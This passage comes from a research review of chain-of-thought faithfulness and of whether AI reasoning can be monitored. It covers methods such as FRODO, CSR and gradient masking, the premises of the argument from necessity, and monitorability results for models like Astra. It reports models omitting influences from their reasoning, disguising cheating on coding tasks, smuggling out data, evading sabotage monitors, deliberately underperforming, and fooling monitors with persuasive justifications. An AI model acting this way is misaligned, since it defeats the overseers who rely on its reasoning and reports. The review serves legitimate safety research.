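The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often, but their reasoning again differed. When the ordinarily trained model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint less and less often as training went on. With the reasoning-only gradient, explicit mentions held steady, and about 90% of the reasoning texts that followed a hint contained the hinted number. The explicit mentions are the better evidence, because any reasoning that follows a hint and states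 its answer will contain the hinted number.

This result is promising because the model never saw a hint in training and had no examples of how to acknowledge one, whereas verbalisation fine-tuning requires such examples. The decline under ordinary training may not be general, since Xiong and colleagues found that outcome rewards often make hints easier to detect early in training. The result concerns what the text reveals. The evidence that the answers also came to depend more on the reasoning comes from the gradient shares and the sufficiency score, and neither involves changing a step to see whether the answer changes too.

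### What each method needs, and how far its gains carry

The methods that alter reasoning need a supply of good alterations, while those that change the training update need only a program that checks final answers, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

| Method | What training needs | Extra cost | What the gain carried over to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRODO | Correct and altered reasoning from a larger model | Two models, one of them trained in two stages | Another set of questions: accuracy up 1.8 and 3.0 points |
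| LIFT | A library of facts | About a day to prepare 1,000 questions for a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters | Two tests that it didn't train on |
| CSR | A trained editor and a checker for steps | 8.7% by its inventors' figures | New kinds of edit: 64% to 76% of answers changed |
| Reward for necessary steps | Extra runs of the same model | About three times the training time | Not tested |
| Update mask and gradient mask | A checker for final answers | Grows with the square of the text's length | Not tested |
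| Reasoning-only gradient | A checker for final answers | Grows in proportion to the text's length | Wrong hints: mentions held steady, but the model followed them as often |

The amount of computation CSR needs depends heavily on how one runs it. In Basu and Chakraborty's version, training took 4.6 times as long as with a reward for correct answers alone. The two masks are computationally demanding because they need an explicit table of attention links between all pairs of tokens, which efficient attention programs avoid storing. The DAPO-Math runs allowed about 11,000 tokens for a question and its response, which makes about 121 million pairs for each attention head in each layer.

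CSR also needs a checker that can recognise a broken step, which is feasible for arithmetic and formal logic but harder for an argument about history or medicine. LIFT can run on any subject its library covers, though Swaroop and colleagues note that specialised fields may lack suitable facts.

Training on altered reasoning risks teaching a model to follow mistakes it should notice, because it rewards the model for following steps like "17 + 25 = 52". Basu and Chakraborty found weak evidence of this across eleven existing models. Those that depended more on individual steps also agreed more often when told that their own reasoning led to a wrong answer, though the correlation (0.53) wasn't statistically significant. Neither Swaroop and colleagues nor Akter and colleagues report how often their trained models still corrected a mistake in writing, so a higher score could partly reflect lost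 self-correction. Changing the update mostly avoids this risk because it involves no planted errors, but Jia and colleagues didn't test whether their models still corrected themselves either.

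## What can an overseer conclude from reasoning that is known to be used?

If one of these methods worked, an overseer would know that the model's written reasoning helps produce its answers. Reading that reasoning would expose misbehaviour only if several other assumptions also held, and training a model to depend on its reasoning ensures at most some of them.

### The argument from necessity

The argument that a model's dependence on its written reasoning helps with safety rests largely on two papers from 2025. Korbak and colleagues argue that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying its weights to an outside computer, would require planning. Since a long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, has to pass through the written reasoning, a monitor could look for the plan there.

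Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. As Bürger and colleagues summarise it, the experiments in which models had concealed an influence used tasks the models could do without reasoning, so the written reasoning could be a rationalisation. When Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used tasks that required reasoning, monitors caught nearly everything.

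Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The harmful behaviour takes a long series of dependent steps.
2. The model can't carry out those steps without writing them down.
3. The steps it writes include the ones that would give the behaviour away.
4. The words have their ordinary meaning.
5. The monitor recognises what it reads.

Korbak and colleagues believe that current models satisfy the second and fourth on tasks that are difficult enough, and call this the "externalized reasoning property". They add that this doesn't guarantee monitorability, because the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

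They also separate necessity from propensity, which is a model's tendency to reason in writing when it doesn't have to. A monitor that relies on propensity can expose misbehaviour, but finding none is weak evidence of safety. Training a model to follow its reasoning mostly affects propensity. A model trained with FRODO or CSR to use its working may still be able to add 17, 25 and 38 without it, and later training could lead it to do so again. Hiding the question comes closer to making the written reasoning necessary, but only for the final answer.

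### Does the behaviour need written steps?

Korbak and colleagues think the first premise probably holds for sabotage and for a model copying its own weights, both of which require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They expect it to fail for some other dangerous actions, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work. For example, an agent with access to a bank account can send money to the wrong place with one short command.

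The second premise has become weaker since they wrote. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more tasks with its written reasoning switched off than earlier models could. In some of these tasks the model must answer immediately with a number, so it can't have moved its reasoning into the answer. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task Astra can do this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to let users switch the reasoning off, but it warns that the same ability lets a model misbehave in more complex ways without writing about it.

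A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, therefore can't rely on the written reasoning alone. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for methods to measure which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning, and for evidence that these aren't enough to cause a catastrophe. These abilities can grow quickly, so developers would need to repeat the measurement for each new model.

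Changes in architecture could weaken the second premise further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's looped layers alarmed several safety experts, who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. But an unusual architecture doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that refines a block of text at a time instead of writing token by token, was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) suggests that the model remained monitorable partly because its reasoning on these tests ran over many blocks, which it still wrote one after another.

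### What the text can leave out

A task can require written steps even when the behaviour that worries the overseer doesn't. For example, a model may need to write out its steps to track 200 swaps, but it can copy a suggested answer without them. In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even where the reasoning is necessary. They suspect that monitoring becomes reliable only when the behaviour itself takes many steps. The tasks that Emmons, Jenner and colleagues used very likely met that condition, which would explain why their monitors did so well, but this is still a hypothesis.

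Reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. One of OpenAI's tests adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to support them without relying on the opinion. This made the influence hard to detect even when the reasoning was long. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor reading only the answers did better with Astra on this test.

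Another test uses coding tasks that a model can't complete honestly. Astra often described its workaround as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score mostly to what the monitor counted as suspicious, and only partly to the milder wording. It doesn't consider that wording clear evidence of deliberate concealment. Reasoning like this could pass every test of causal dependence without showing the overseer that the model was cheating.

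### Do the words mean what they appear to mean?

Korbak and colleagues base the fourth premise on the fact that models first learn to write from human text, so they tend to use words in their reasoning much as people do. Large amounts of outcome-reward training could weaken this tendency, because the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the text.

The premise seems to hold so far, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. If Astra can't do this, a monitor can still find the written steps when a task requires them, and evading the monitor is mainly possible on tasks that don't require written steps. The finding can't rule out a kind of code that OpenAI didn't test for.

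Astra has much more control over its reasoning than earlier models. A set of tests called CoT-Control gives a model a problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI now reports success rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI reported this measure, succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

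In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except a trivia question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. The answer clearly didn't depend on the description, which needn't contain a hidden code, since recalling a fact takes no written steps.

### Can the monitor make use of what it reads?

Even a complete and honest account is useless to a monitor that can't judge it. In November 2026, Li and colleagues argued that evidence of either faithfulness or monitorability doesn't establish the other. They offer a case study for each direction, both mainly using DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model.

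In the first, the model examined programs for security flaws. Li and colleagues found a direction in its internal activity that was associated with spotting a flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This suggests that something related to the stated reasoning influenced the answer. Three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. In one case, all three accepted a coherent but technically wrong account of how a program could write past the end of its memory.

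The second study used misleading hints attributed to an authority. A GPT-5.4 monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into those where the hint had changed the answer and those where it hadn't. But seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the change all failed, so the monitor's success didn't reveal how the hint worked.

The position is sound, but the studies support it less firmly than these figures suggest. The comparison with random directions was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.051$), so it isn't clear that the security reasoning was faithful. In the study of hints, the monitor also received the correct answer, and a rule that checked only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's score doesn't show whether reading the reasoning helped.

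Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a "licensing statement" to each such claim to keep them apart. The statement lists the property claimed, the material examined and the links the claim requires, and marks each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. A claim is licensed if every link is supported, conditionally licensed if some links are assumed and the rest are supported, and not licensed if any link is unsupported. Their example is a university that checks whether a tutoring assistant defers to authority.

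| Link | Evidence | Proposed use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to reasoning | Unsupported: 73% of texts mention the authority, but no test ties this to the model's computation | Show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer | Not licensed |
| Reasoning to answer | Assumed: nobody altered the text | Treat the answer as based on the stated reasoning | Conditionally licensed |
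| Reasoning and answer to monitor | Supported: 22 of 22 cases correct | Flag answers that an authority swayed, in similar cases | Licensed |

If a model were trained to use its reasoning, and its answers then changed as expected when someone edited the text, the second link, in the middle row, would become "supported" and the other two would stay as they were. The licence in the last row is less useful than it sounds, because the "similar cases" are ones where the monitor already has the correct answer. A university in that position could simply compare the answers.

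Giving a monitor the reasoning can even make it miss more violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) reports on a security simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference or said how many records it is based on. A persuasive justification may have made violations look acceptable, and AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. At OpenAI's request, AISI had temporarily used only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, so it couldn't check whether an unrelated monitor would have done better.

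### How developers measure monitorability

The most widely used tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues first released in 2025. In all three kinds of test, a model does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. Intervention tests, which include the hint test, change something in the input and check whether the monitor can detect the effect of that change. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of a few theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can detect something about the result, such as cheating on a coding task.

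Xiong and colleagues used the same score. It combines the share of cases the monitor correctly detects with the share it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In October 2026, Guan and colleagues also published the upper and lower limits on the true detection rate that Fu and colleagues had derived separately.

Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally rises as models write longer reasoning, and that monitors do much better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions. OpenAI's results for Astra repeat both findings on average, but show a decline in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol.

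| What the monitor reads, besides the input | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Less monitorable at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final outputs only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often omits what the monitor needs, and is more often empty or nearly empty. The gain in the second row is partly due to how Astra happened to misbehave. In one test, both models smuggled out confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous places while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them more subtly. OpenAI says Astra scored better on this test because it was worse at hiding the violation.

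The models in these results had not been asked to evade a monitor. When OpenAI instructed models to carry out hidden sabotage during a coding task, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. If a model does badly on a test of its abilities, however, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose, and Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when instructed to. In another test, just telling Astra about a monitor could lead it to shorten its reasoning.

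Other developers have begun to report results on the public version of the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam matches GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests and one of the intervention tests. Beam's developers first check that an intervention has a real effect. They keep a question only if the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the behaviour is entirely above zero. They then calculate the score from separate responses. With 15 responses in each group, for example, a question would pass if the number showing the behaviour rose from 3 to 9, but not if it rose from 3 to 6.

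A score from these tests may not hold in ordinary use. Exame reports that in November 2026 OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but 4.6% to 23.5% of the time in real coding work. If a model reasons differently when it suspects a test, it could be easier or harder to monitor in ordinary use.

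### The dispute over training the reasoning itself

Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding or penalising the reasoning text itself adds a pressure that rewarding only correct answers doesn't. If training penalises unwanted thoughts, a model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. Penalising unwanted outputs can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both the output and the reasoning.

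The rewards for dependence described earlier also put pressure on the text, even though they are meant to make it more useful. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish aligned, orthogonal and conflicting pressures. We can apply this distinction by asking whether the text that earns the most reward also helps the model get its answer. On a hard sum, a reward for useful working is aligned with the reward for the right total. On an easy sum, a reward for settling on the answer late encourages text the model doesn't need, so the two rewards are orthogonal at best. The pressures conflict when the answer earns reward for exploiting a loophole and the text loses reward for mentioning it. A reward for dependence doesn't create this conflict by itself, but adding a penalty from a monitor could.

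Jia and colleagues steer the training update without scoring the text. This still changes how the model learns to write, so it needs the same monitorability checks as any other training.

Korbak and colleagues find it plausible that some forms of training on the reasoning could make models reason more safely, and they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in behaviour. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because the risk of embarrassment from showing it could push developers to train it to look safe.

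OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. This doesn't guarantee that no grader ever saw it, and there is reason for caution because graders accidentally read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning behind recent OpenAI models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

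Even if no grader influenced Astra's reasoning, it still became less monitorable than before. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the CoT-Control study found that outcome-reward training reduced such control more than tenfold in earlier models. OpenAI is still looking for the cause, but is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase. The increase coincided with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

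OpenAI currently monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for outside customers, using the reasoning and the actions together. It treats training the model to behave well as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but also says the results make it important to develop ways of auditing a model beyond its written reasoning. Alternatives under study include monitoring a model's internal activity and training it to confess. OpenAI says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.
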